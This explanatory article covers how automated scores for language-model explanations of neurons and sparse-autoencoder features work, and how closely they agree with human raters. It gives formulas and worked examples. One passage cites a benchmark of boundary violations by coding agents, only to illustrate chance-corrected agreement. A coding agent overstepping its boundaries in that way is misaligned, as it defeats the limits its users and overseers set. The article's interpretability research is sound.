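# How far automated explanation scores for neurons and features can be trusted

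## What is an automated explanation score?

An automated explanation score is a number that grades a short description of what kind of input makes one small part of a neural network respond. A language model writes this description, called an explanation. A language model, often a different one, then uses the explanation to predict where in unfamiliar text that part will respond. The score measures how closely the predictions match what the network does. People who study the inside of language models rely heavily on these scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) call them the main instrument for assessing how interpretable a model's learned features are.

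### Neurons, features and activations

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last list to predict the next token. A neuron is one position in such a list. Its activation on a token is the number at that position, and the neuron "responds" to a token when that number is high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader word "unit" for any part of a network that produces a single number for each input.

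The practice of scoring explanations goes back to 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, picked the five with the highest activations for each neuron, and showed these to GPT-4 along with the activation on every token. GPT-4 replied with a short phrase for each neuron, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", an example given in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. GPT-4 then used only the phrase to predict activations on fresh excerpts, and the team scored the phrase by how well the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 being a perfect score. The team also checked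 the scores against the preferences of human readers. Over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, but the vast majority scored badly.

Neurons are hard to explain partly because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things that no short phrase covers. Much of the later work therefore explains the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs with many thousands of features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a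 time. People can't examine many thousands of features by hand, so language models both write and grade the explanations.

### From passages to a score

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a real feature. They first run ten million tokens of web text through the model, 256 tokens at a time, and record the feature's activation on every token. The feature is active in phrases about things that return, or people who circle back or retreat, and inactive in a phrase about frozen pizzas and snacks. About 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Google's model Gemma 2 9B could not be explained because they did not activate once in the ten million tokens.

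The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Its prompt contains 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each excerpt. For this feature it generates the explanation "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and adds that these often indicate a return or a reversal. Because the excerpts are short, a feature that depends on text a page earlier will probably get a poor explanation. Paulo and colleagues leave such features for later work.

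The scorer gets the explanation and a new set of passages, but has no access to the network. In the illustration, it returns a one for each passage in which it predicts the feature will be active and a zero for each of the others. The researchers compare these predictions with the recorded activations, and the agreement is the score. Oikarinen and colleagues ask for separate sets of text for writing and scoring explanations, because an explanation can fit the excerpts it came from but little other text.

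### What the scorer has to do

Ones and zeros are only one possible form of answer. The simulation score, the oldest of the measures in common use, asks for more: the scorer predicts a strength for every token, say from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\mu_a)(s_i-\mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

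Here $a_i$ is the unit's real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the scorer's prediction of it, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each series. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. If the unit responds to only one of ten tokens, a scorer that picks out exactly that token gets 1 whatever strength it predicts, because correlation ignores scale. If the scorer also marks one other token just as strongly, the score drops to 0.67. Most units are inactive on most text, so researchers usually compute the score on a mix of random passages and passages that activate the unit most strongly, which is known as top-and-random sampling.

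For the detection score, the scorer gives a yes or no to each whole passage, without needing to know which token activated the unit. EleutherAI, a research group that published an early version of the method in 2024, drew five activating passages from each tenth of the unit's activation range, added twenty random passages that did not activate the unit, and showed the scorer a few passages at a time, with the two kinds mixed. The score is either the scorer's accuracy or the probability that it ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. When the two kinds of passage are weighted equally, guessing gives a score of 0.5.

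For the fuzzing score, the scorer sees passages with marked tokens and judges whether the unit responds to those tokens. In EleutherAI's version, all the passages activate the unit. Five of every seven have correct marks, and the other two have marks on randomly chosen tokens that don't activate it. An explanation that names the right words but misses the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend computing both. They also cite cost as a reason to move away from simulation. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

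In one of their examples, an explanation about feminine third-person pronouns and nouns for women scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A rambling explanation about nouns that refer to people, places, ideas or concepts scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. That fuzzing score is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced purity in *FADE*. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the explanation (0 for absent, 1 for partly present, 2 for clearly present) and predicts nothing about the unit. The researchers discard the passages rated 1, rank the rest by the unit's real activation, and check whether those rated 2 rank highest. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reuses the measure, describes it as a retrieval test. A purity near 1 means that the unit activates most strongly on passages that clearly express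 the concept. Purity falls when unrelated passages activate the unit just as strongly, as they do with a polysemantic unit.

### Too broad and too narrow

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many passages where the feature does not activate, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop".

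Precision and recall distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit, and it is low when the explanation is too broad. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers, and it is low when the explanation is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary "pets" neuron that activates on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Their third measure, intersection over union, is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

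| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Dog" has a recall of 0.67 because it covers two of the three activating pictures, and a precision of 1 because both dogs activate the neuron. "Animal" has a recall of 1 because it covers all three activating pictures, but a precision of only 0.5 because it fits all six. Recall alone can't be used to tell "pet" from "animal", and precision alone can't be used to tell "pet" from "cat". Intersection over union and Pearson correlation are both highest for "pet", the right answer. On these six pictures, the correlation is 0.71 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". It is undefined for "animal" because a prediction that never varies has a standard deviation of zero.

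Puri and colleagues use "precision" for what was recall in the pets example. They treat the unit as the detector and the concept as the thing to detect, so their precision is the share of strongly activating passages that fit the explanation. Purity is the average of this precision over many activation thresholds.

### What a high score might be taken to show

If an explanation scores 0.9, then at minimum, the particular scorer used, given that explanation, predicted the unit's activations well on the passages tested.

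People who browse a library of explained features usually want the stronger property of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is true of what the unit responds to on all inputs, including untested ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a strict standard, treating an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to the concept. A test covers only a sample of inputs, and that sample is often unrepresentative. Paulo and colleagues estimate that the passages that activate an SAE feature make up less than 0.01% of those that matter for judging it, yet these passages commonly make up half of a test or more. OpenAI also warned in 2023 that its explanations describe a correlation, so even a high-scoring one might do very poorly on text unlike the text used to score it.

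An explanation that correctly describes when a unit activates may not describe what the unit does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model expect a capital letter next, or it might help to count sentences, and the explanation "activates on full stops" fits both. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple pattern in the input accounts for when it activates. Its detection score was 0.6. Among the features they tested in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, those with low fuzzing scores were slightly more likely to have effects on the output that were easy to explain. This is some evidence against treating a fuzzing score as a general measure of how well researchers understand a feature.

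Some scores do measure the effect on the model's output. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes one from OpenAI's study. The researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the scorer's predictions, measure how far the model's next-token probabilities shift, and divide this by the shift from using the neuron's average activation instead. The score is one minus that ratio, so it reaches 1 when the swap doesn't change the probabilities. This procedure takes a lot of compute, and the study mostly used correlation as a reasonable substitute. Puri and colleagues turn a unit's activation up or down and count how often the generated text expresses the concept. They call the result "faithfulness", a narrower use of the word than usual because it leaves out what the unit responds to.

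Finally, an explanation can be true without being useful. It may not help an engineer find and suppress the feature behind an unwanted behavior, or help an auditor tell whether the model is hiding something. OpenAI remarked that most of its well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Oikarinen and colleagues consider the general aim of better understanding too vague to measure, so they settle for a narrower one, a readable approximation of how inputs map to activations. That is sensible for comparing metrics, but a good result by that standard is little evidence that an explanation would help the engineer or the auditor. Testing that requires setting a task and comparing people who have the explanations with people who do not.

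### Reliability and validity

An automated explanation score, like any measurement, can be judged on its reliability and its validity, which need different evidence. Reliability is how much the score stays the same when arbitrary choices change, such as which passages were sampled. Validity is how well the score measures what people take it to measure.

Van der Ben and colleagues drew five random samples of one feature's activating passages and had a fresh explanation written from each. The five explanations meant nearly the same thing, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so a researcher could have judged the feature well or badly explained depending on the sample. The detection score was 0.65 all five times, so for this feature detection was reliable and simulation was not. But a score can be the same every time and still measure something other than the quality of the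 explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues study only reliability, which they regard as a precondition for any claim about validity. Testing validity requires comparing the score with something outside it, such as a human reader's judgement or a unit whose meaning is already known.

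## How closely do the scores match human raters?

One way to check an explanation score is to compare it with human judgements of the same material. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) call human evaluation the gold standard and accept language-model scorers only so far as their judgements correlate strongly with those of people. Most recent studies report close agreement, but their human raters did quite different tasks, so the figures support different claims.

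In some studies, people did the scorer's job of predicting from an explanation which passages would activate the unit. If their predictions match the scorer's, the language model is a reasonable substitute for a human predictor. If the people's predictions match the recorded activations, the explanation is a usable guide to the unit, at least on the passages tested.

In other studies, people rated how plausible an explanation was. If their ratings match the score, that is evidence that the score tracks plausibility. In some studies, people judged the unit itself from passages that activate it, without seeing an explanation. Their judgments can show that the unit has a pattern people recognize, but not whether any particular explanation is correct.

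### Predicting activations

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a new way to train SAEs and used automated scores to check that the features stayed as interpretable as before. Their scorer, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, read a one-sentence explanation of a feature and predicted which of 15 unfamiliar passages would activate it. To check the scorer, they recruited three annotators at their university, with high-school-level English, to repeat the procedure on 30 features. On average, 97.3% of each annotator's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, which works out at 36 disagreements in 1,350.

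The annotators saw the same activating passages as the explainer, wrote their own explanations, and predicted from those rather than from the machine's. So the 97.3% compares the whole human process, from activating passages to predictions, with the whole automated one. In one way this is a harder test than having both predict from the same explanation, because the two explanations could have differed. But it doesn't show whether people can use the machine's explanations.

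The scores agreed less well than the predictions did. When Jin and colleagues compared each feature's score from GPT-5-mini with its score from each annotator, the correlation averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. Agreement was probably lower because the scores were bunched near the top, with averages of about 0.92, and so varied little. One different answer out of 15 moves a feature's score by 0.07. That probably matters little for comparing whole SAEs, which is what Jin and colleagues wanted to do, but it matters more for ranking single features.

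### Agreement beyond chance

A match of 97.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because two raters who never read the passages would still agree on many of them. If both mostly answer "no", they'll mostly agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers, and $P_e$ is the share expected if each rater said "yes" at their usual rate but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

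If 4 of a test's 14 passages are active and two raters each say "yes" to 4 passages, they would by chance both say "yes" to (4/14)² = 0.08 of the passages and both say "no" to (10/14)² = 0.51, so the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is 0.59. An observed match of 97.3% then gives a kappa of (0.973 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.93. Jin and colleagues used 15 passages per feature, for which the same match gives a kappa of 0.93 if 4 are active and 0.78 if only 1 is. Their agreement is well above chance in either case.

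Correcting for chance agreement makes more difference in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), which explained a different kind of unit, the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model. These are subnetworks that the model uses for some tokens and not for others. People who did the same labelling task as the scorer agreed with it on 85.7% of the answers. Kappa was only 0.60, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64%. The human labellers agreed with each other on 80.7% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.49. The scorer therefore agreed with people at least as closely as they agreed with each other, but this is a weak standard because the people agreed only loosely.

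Kappa can also be misleading when one answer is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, compares language-model judges with human annotators. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds that hardly ever occurred. When nearly every case is a non-violation, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements can reduce kappa to about zero even though the match rate stays high. Most units are inactive on most text, so a test that sampled passages at their natural rate would have the same problem. Readers need to know what share of the passages was active to interpret either a match rate or a kappa.

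### Predictions checked against the unit

Comparing people's predictions with the unit's real activations tests an explanation more directly. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, did this with SAEs trained on a search system's numerical representations of medical texts. A typical description is that a neuron reacts to documents and queries about bone tissue and bone regeneration. Five medical experts each read a description and a passage, then answered whether the neuron would activate, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Half of the 30 passages did activate their neuron. The experts' average answer correlated at 0.81 with the real activations and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, for a kappa of 0.80. In all three errors, the experts missed a passage that activated its neuron.

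*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write explanations, gave its annotators a harder task. For each of 50 features, they read an explanation, without knowing which method had produced it, and chose which of two texts activated the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other not at all, but the two were similar in meaning, so an explanation that gave only the general topic would have helped little. With the new model's explanations, three annotators chose correctly 43.67 times out of 50 on average, compared with 25 for guessing. This was the best result of any method tested.

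### Rating plausibility

In the oldest study in the field, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons. GPT-4 both wrote explanations and used them to predict activations, so it might have succeeded through wording that didn't convey the same meaning to people. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred the explanations with higher scores, which is evidence against this. OpenAI still judged GPT-4's explanations worse than human ones, and GPT-4's predictions of activations had not reached human quality either.

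A preference only ranks explanations against each other. A rater can prefer one explanation even when both are poor, and in 2023 most of GPT-4's explanations were poor. So the contractors' preferences support using the score to choose between explanations, but they are weak evidence that a score of 0.8 means an explanation is mostly right.

An automated explanation may outscore a human-written one without being better. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, whose explanations of units in the language model BERT scored higher than human ones. To compute the score, a language model writes new text to fit the explanation, and the researchers measure how strongly that text activates the unit. The same model also wrote SASC's explanations, so they may have scored higher because they were better, or only because the model was good at writing text to fit its own phrasing.

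Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did a more careful study in *From Input to Output*. They built an agent that investigates an SAE feature and writes one statement each on what activates the feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. For instance, a feature may activate on "cat" and "kitten" and make the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model behind the agent, then grades the statement about the connection from 1 to 5. The pass mark is 4, which requires a clear relation with representative evidence from both the input and the output.

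Two researchers with experience of interpreting SAEs rated the plausibility of the same statements for 40 features, without seeing the grades or each other's ratings. Using the same pass mark, one researcher agreed with DeepSeek's pass decision on 38 features and the other on 37. The researchers agreed with each other on 92.5% of pass decisions, with a kappa of 0.83. If chance agreement with the model was about the same as it was between the researchers, 38 and 37 matches give kappas of about 0.88 and 0.83. The Spearman (rank) correlations between the grades and each researcher's ratings were 0.81 and 0.78, nearly as high as the 0.87 between the two researchers.

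This is good evidence that DeepSeek's grade tracks what informed readers find plausible, but it doesn't show that the connection is real. All three judges could give a 4 to a neat but mistaken story about cats and cuteness. The comparison with human ratings also covers only the grade for the connection, not the agent's separate score for the first statement, which describes what activates the feature. Liu and colleagues compute that score by running specially written sentences through the network.

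Agreement can also be poor. For *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), which looks for features that could steer a model's higher-level behavior, a large Qwen3 model and a panel of three psychologists judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. Qwen3 accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. The paper emphasizes that Qwen3 caught 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but acknowledges that precision still requires human oversight. The psychologists rejected 183 of Qwen3's 286 picks, nearly two thirds. They agreed with Qwen3 on 70% of the candidates, but the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31.

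How well language-model judges agree with human raters seems to depend a good deal on what they are asked to score. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies explanations of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. It reports agreement between human annotators and language-model judges as weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement. These were 0.86 and 0.75 for two measures of the finished explanation, but 0.48 for whether the agent had a sound plan for validating it, the measure most closely related to finding out whether the explanation is true. The human annotators also agreed less with each other on the plan.

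### Judging the unit without an explanation

Raters can also judge features directly, without judging explanations. In 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this approach to evaluate two new SAE designs. Raters in the first study scored features from Gated and standard SAEs, and raters in a later study scored features from JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. In both studies, raters weren't told which SAE a feature came from. This kept them from favoring the new design, so ratings like these are a fair way to compare the interpretability of SAEs. They can't validate an explanation, because the raters weren't judging one.

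Paulo and Belrose turned this kind of judgement into a test with right and wrong answers. They showed a rater five short passages, four of which activated a feature to a similar degree. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. They marked the activating tokens to help the rater see the pattern, and marked random tokens in the intruder so that it wouldn't stand out. A feature's score was the share of intruders the rater found, and guessing would give 20%.

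Paulo and Belrose acted as the human raters for 56 features in SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and only one in seven scored under 30%. They then gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, but were lower for most features. Paulo and Belrose welcome the lower scores because they suggest that the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't find.

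On a smaller set of 40 features, with only three to five trials each, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's, so its apparent agreement with humans depended partly on which rater it was compared with.

Claude's intruder scores correlated with human intruder scores at 0.84 when both did the same task without an explanation. The usual explanation scores correlated less strongly with the human scores, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, so detection scores account for a quarter of the variation in the human scores. Noise in the human scores, which rest on 10 to 20 trials per feature, can't explain the whole gap, because Claude's scores were compared with the same human scores. The explanation itself is probably part of the problem. A person may see what four passages have in common while the explainer's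 sentence leaves it out, and the feature then gets a detection score that is too low. Paulo and Belrose also doubt that every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits into a few words.

A method that takes less compute did no better than detection. It uses a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, and checks whether the activating passages lie close together. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embeddings reflect the general context and little about the token that activates the feature.

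### Why agreement leaves faithfulness open

When a person and a scorer make the same predictions, it shows that they understand the explanation similarly, but the comparison doesn't involve the unit's actual activations. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the explanation is about words for round or circular shapes, and one of the test passages mentions the eleventh round of a racing series. A person and GPT-5-mini would probably both predict that the feature is inactive there, because a round of racing is not a shape. If the feature responds to the word "round" in any sense, both predictions would be wrong.

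The match rate can be high even when the explanation is completely false. Suppose both readers got the explanation "text about government economic policy" for the feature that responds to round shapes. It's easy to tell which passages are about economic policy, so the readers' match rate would be close to 100%, but the explanation's score would be very low.

The figures from Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini and the human annotators often made the same errors. The model's average score was about 0.92, so it was wrong about the feature on roughly 8% of the passages. The annotators, who had studied the activating passages and written their own explanations, disagreed with it on only 2.7%. If the 30 features in the human study were typical, an annotator gave the same wrong answer as the model on at least 5% of the passages, or about two thirds of the model's errors.

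A high match rate therefore lets researchers read the automated score as roughly the score a human predictor would have earned. It also answers the worry that the scorer uses explanations in some way that people don't. But a human predictor given the same passages would also have given full marks to an explanation that was too broad if none of the passages showed the problem.

Bouchacourt and Brison checked people's predictions against real activations, so their check does depend on how the unit behaves. The choice of passages still limits what such a check can find. Their main automated score counts a text as activating only if the neuron is among the 20 strongest on that text, although up to 64 can be active at once, so it leaves out the neuron's weaker activations. In an additional automated run covering all 64 ranks, the scorer tended to give lower probabilities of activation to texts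 on which the neuron ranked lower.

### Small samples and selection by score

All these studies are small, as Bouchacourt and Brison say of their own. The last column of the table below gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the units were a random sample.

| Study | Raters | Units | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 3 annotators | 30 | correlation of 0.74 between scores | 0.52 to 0.87 |
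| Liu and colleagues | 2 SAE researchers | 40 | 38 and 37 matching pass decisions | 83% to 99% and 80% to 98% |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 5 medical experts | 30 | 27 correct predictions | 73% to 98% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 2 researchers | 56 | correlation of 0.85 between scores | 0.76 to 0.91 |

With only 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 could reflect anything from a moderate relationship to a strong one. More predictions per feature would make each score more precise, but each annotator's 450 predictions still cover only 30 features. The medical experts' result is based on 30 neurons with one passage each, which is far too little to judge any single description. It also pools five people's answers, and an average of five is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group.

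How a study selects its units matters at least as much as how many it tests. Bouchacourt and Brison drew their 30 neurons at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores. Their result therefore shows that high-scoring descriptions usually work for experts, but not that the score separates good descriptions from bad ones, because the test included no low-scoring descriptions. The experts might have done nearly as well with those, in which case the score would be a poor guide to which descriptions people can use. The experts' 0.81 also isn't comparable to the average of 0.44 that the automated scorer, a small medical language model, reached on texts from the same collection, because that average covers ordinary neurons as well as the best ones.

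Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing features with low, middle and high grades. Their raters saw failures as well as successes, so 38 matches out of 40 is evidence that the grade separates plausible interpretations from implausible ones. However, the match rate applies to a deliberately mixed sample. Failures were rarer among all 250 features in their main experiment, where 80% of the agent's final interpretations passed all three of its tests.

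## Are human ratings a sound standard?

Agreement with human raters supports a score only if the raters are right about the neuron or feature. Crowd workers are often careless. A more serious problem is that many studies ask raters a question they can answer correctly without finding out whether the explanation is true.

### Ratings of the strongest examples

Oikarinen and colleagues describe what is perhaps the most common human test of an explanation. Researchers show raters the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and ask whether the explanation describes them. The score is the share of those inputs that fit, so it measures only recall. Inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit can't lower the score, however many there are. For the imaginary pets neuron, "animal" would get a perfect score. The raters would be right that dogs and cats are animals, but they would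 never be shown a bear, which is also an animal and doesn't activate the neuron.

Under this test, a broad explanation is always the safe choice. An automated score that also favors broad explanations will agree well with ratings like these, and that agreement will look like evidence that the score is valid.

### Patterns that come from the text

Raters who see only the strongest examples can also mistake a property of the text for a property of the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an early language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's last layer produced 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each number as one neuron's activation. For a given neuron, they took the ten sentences with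 the highest activations in a collection.

In the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A rater who had seen only the Quora sentences would have had good reason to approve an explanation that the neuron responds to questions about the meaning of songs.

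To find out how common this was, the study had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or a random draw. It covered 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions (mixtures of all the neurons, with random weights) and 29 random sets of sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. But the pattern often changed from one collection to another, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

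People found meaning in random directions as often as in real neurons, even though there is no particular reason for a random mixture of neurons to represent anything. A theme in a unit's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the unit encodes that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar numbers, so that the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so each has different sentences at the far end of a given direction. Some of the patterns probably depended on who was annotating, since one annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions and another recorded 30 in 52.

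Some of the patterns were real. The team also checked how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in any one collection, and for 1.9% in all four, which is still well above chance.

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing interpretations on several datasets. A mixed dataset may partly serve the same purpose. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and reports that each set of top examples came from at least two of them. It also notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. The BERT study is also old and small, and it looked at whole-sentence representations, so its figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron may not hold for SAE features.

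### Ratings across the whole range

The obvious remedy is to show raters inputs from the unit's whole activation range, but this is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to do it for image models. Raters read an explanation, look at 15 images and select those that contain the concept, without judging the neuron itself. The researchers then compute the Pearson correlation between these labels and the neuron's recorded activations. An explanation that is too broad now scores worse, because images that fit it but don't activate the neuron lower the correlation.

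Labelling all 50,000 images in the test collection would cost about $600 for one explanation. A small random sample isn't enough, because most concepts are rare. If one image in a thousand shows the concept, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples, which would make it impossible to calculate a correlation.

The team uses importance sampling, which draws the informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Let $\bar a_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the label for that image, each standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average of their products over all $N$ images.

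An image matters to this average in proportion to the size of its product, so the ideal method would draw each image with probability proportional to $|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$. Nobody has the labels before the study, so the researchers substitute guesses from SigLIP, a cheap model that judges how well an image matches a phrase. They keep a fifth of the probability uniform, which gives every image some chance of selection. If $q_i$ is the probability of drawing image $i$, the estimate from a sample $S$ of $n$ images is:

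$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

The fraction in front of each product corrects for the uneven sampling, so an image ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. Inaccurate guesses from SigLIP make the estimate noisier but shouldn't bias it. The method needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

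### Pooling unreliable answers

Human raters also make mistakes. In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers were wrong about 23% of the time when labelling images whose correct categories the team already knew. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard. A rater who errs on 23% of images, whatever they show, will correctly mark about 8 of the lizard images and wrongly mark about 228 others. Even a much lower error rate would be a problem for a concept this rare.

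A majority vote among three raters treats two votes as settling the matter. The team uses Bayes' rule instead to estimate the probability that the concept is present. If raters err at rate $\eta$, the concept has a prior probability $\pi$ of being present, and $k$ of $m$ raters say "yes", then:

$$P(\text{present})=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}+(1-\pi)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

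With an error rate of 0.23 and a fixed prior of 0.05, two "yes" answers out of three give a probability of 0.15, and three out of three give 0.66. The prior can also come from SigLIP, and if that prior is 0.5, two out of three give 0.77. Pooling ratings this way cuts the number needed by a factor of about 3, and the two techniques together cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

The main study covered 100 neurons from each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, with explanations from five methods. For each neuron and explanation, three raters labelled each of 180 images. The ratings cost $2.16 per explanation and $2,160 in total. Based on the trial, the team expected its estimates to be off by about 20% of the true correlation with SigLIP's priors and 25% with the fixed prior. With a 20% error, a true correlation of 0.20 would typically be estimated at about 0.16 or 0.24.

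### Which explanations did best

The table gives average correlations for the two image models combined.

| Method | How it finds an explanation | SigLIP's priors | Fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits concepts to the whole activation range | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches the neuron to concepts using CLIP, an image-and-text model | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | picks the category that best separates high from low activations | 0.132 | 0.081 |
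| MAIA | has a language-model agent run experiments with images | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | has language models describe the top images | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations performed best, even though the study limited it to one concept per neuron and it normally combines several. The researchers think it did best because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, the two methods that rely on large language models, did no better than the simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to uneven quality and to a focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes explanations too specific.

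The size of Linear Explanations' lead is somewhat suspect because the version in the study learned its explanations from SigLIP's labels, and SigLIP also supplied the priors behind the higher figures. With the fixed prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant for either image model, although its lead over the other three methods is. A test that used no human raters gives the ranking some support. For each new category of image, the team chose the neuron whose explanation best matched the category's name, then checked how well that neuron recognized the category. The neurons chosen using Linear Explanations did best on all three datasets, though on one they beat those chosen using CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001.

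All the correlations are low. This may be partly due to the neurons themselves, since one in ResNet-50 activates for both trains and invertebrates. A ViT-B-16 neuron that seems to respond only to mountain goats scored above 0.5. Paulo and Belrose point out that scores based on explanations reflect both the quality of the explanation and how interpretable the unit is, without separating them.

Weak activations may also be hard for any explanation to predict. *SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that for concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with a concept, only the highest activations reliably signal the concept. If neurons are similar, a correlation over the whole range is a harsh test. But that wouldn't justify rating only the top examples, which still leaves out every image that fits the explanation without activating the neuron.

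### How good are the raters?

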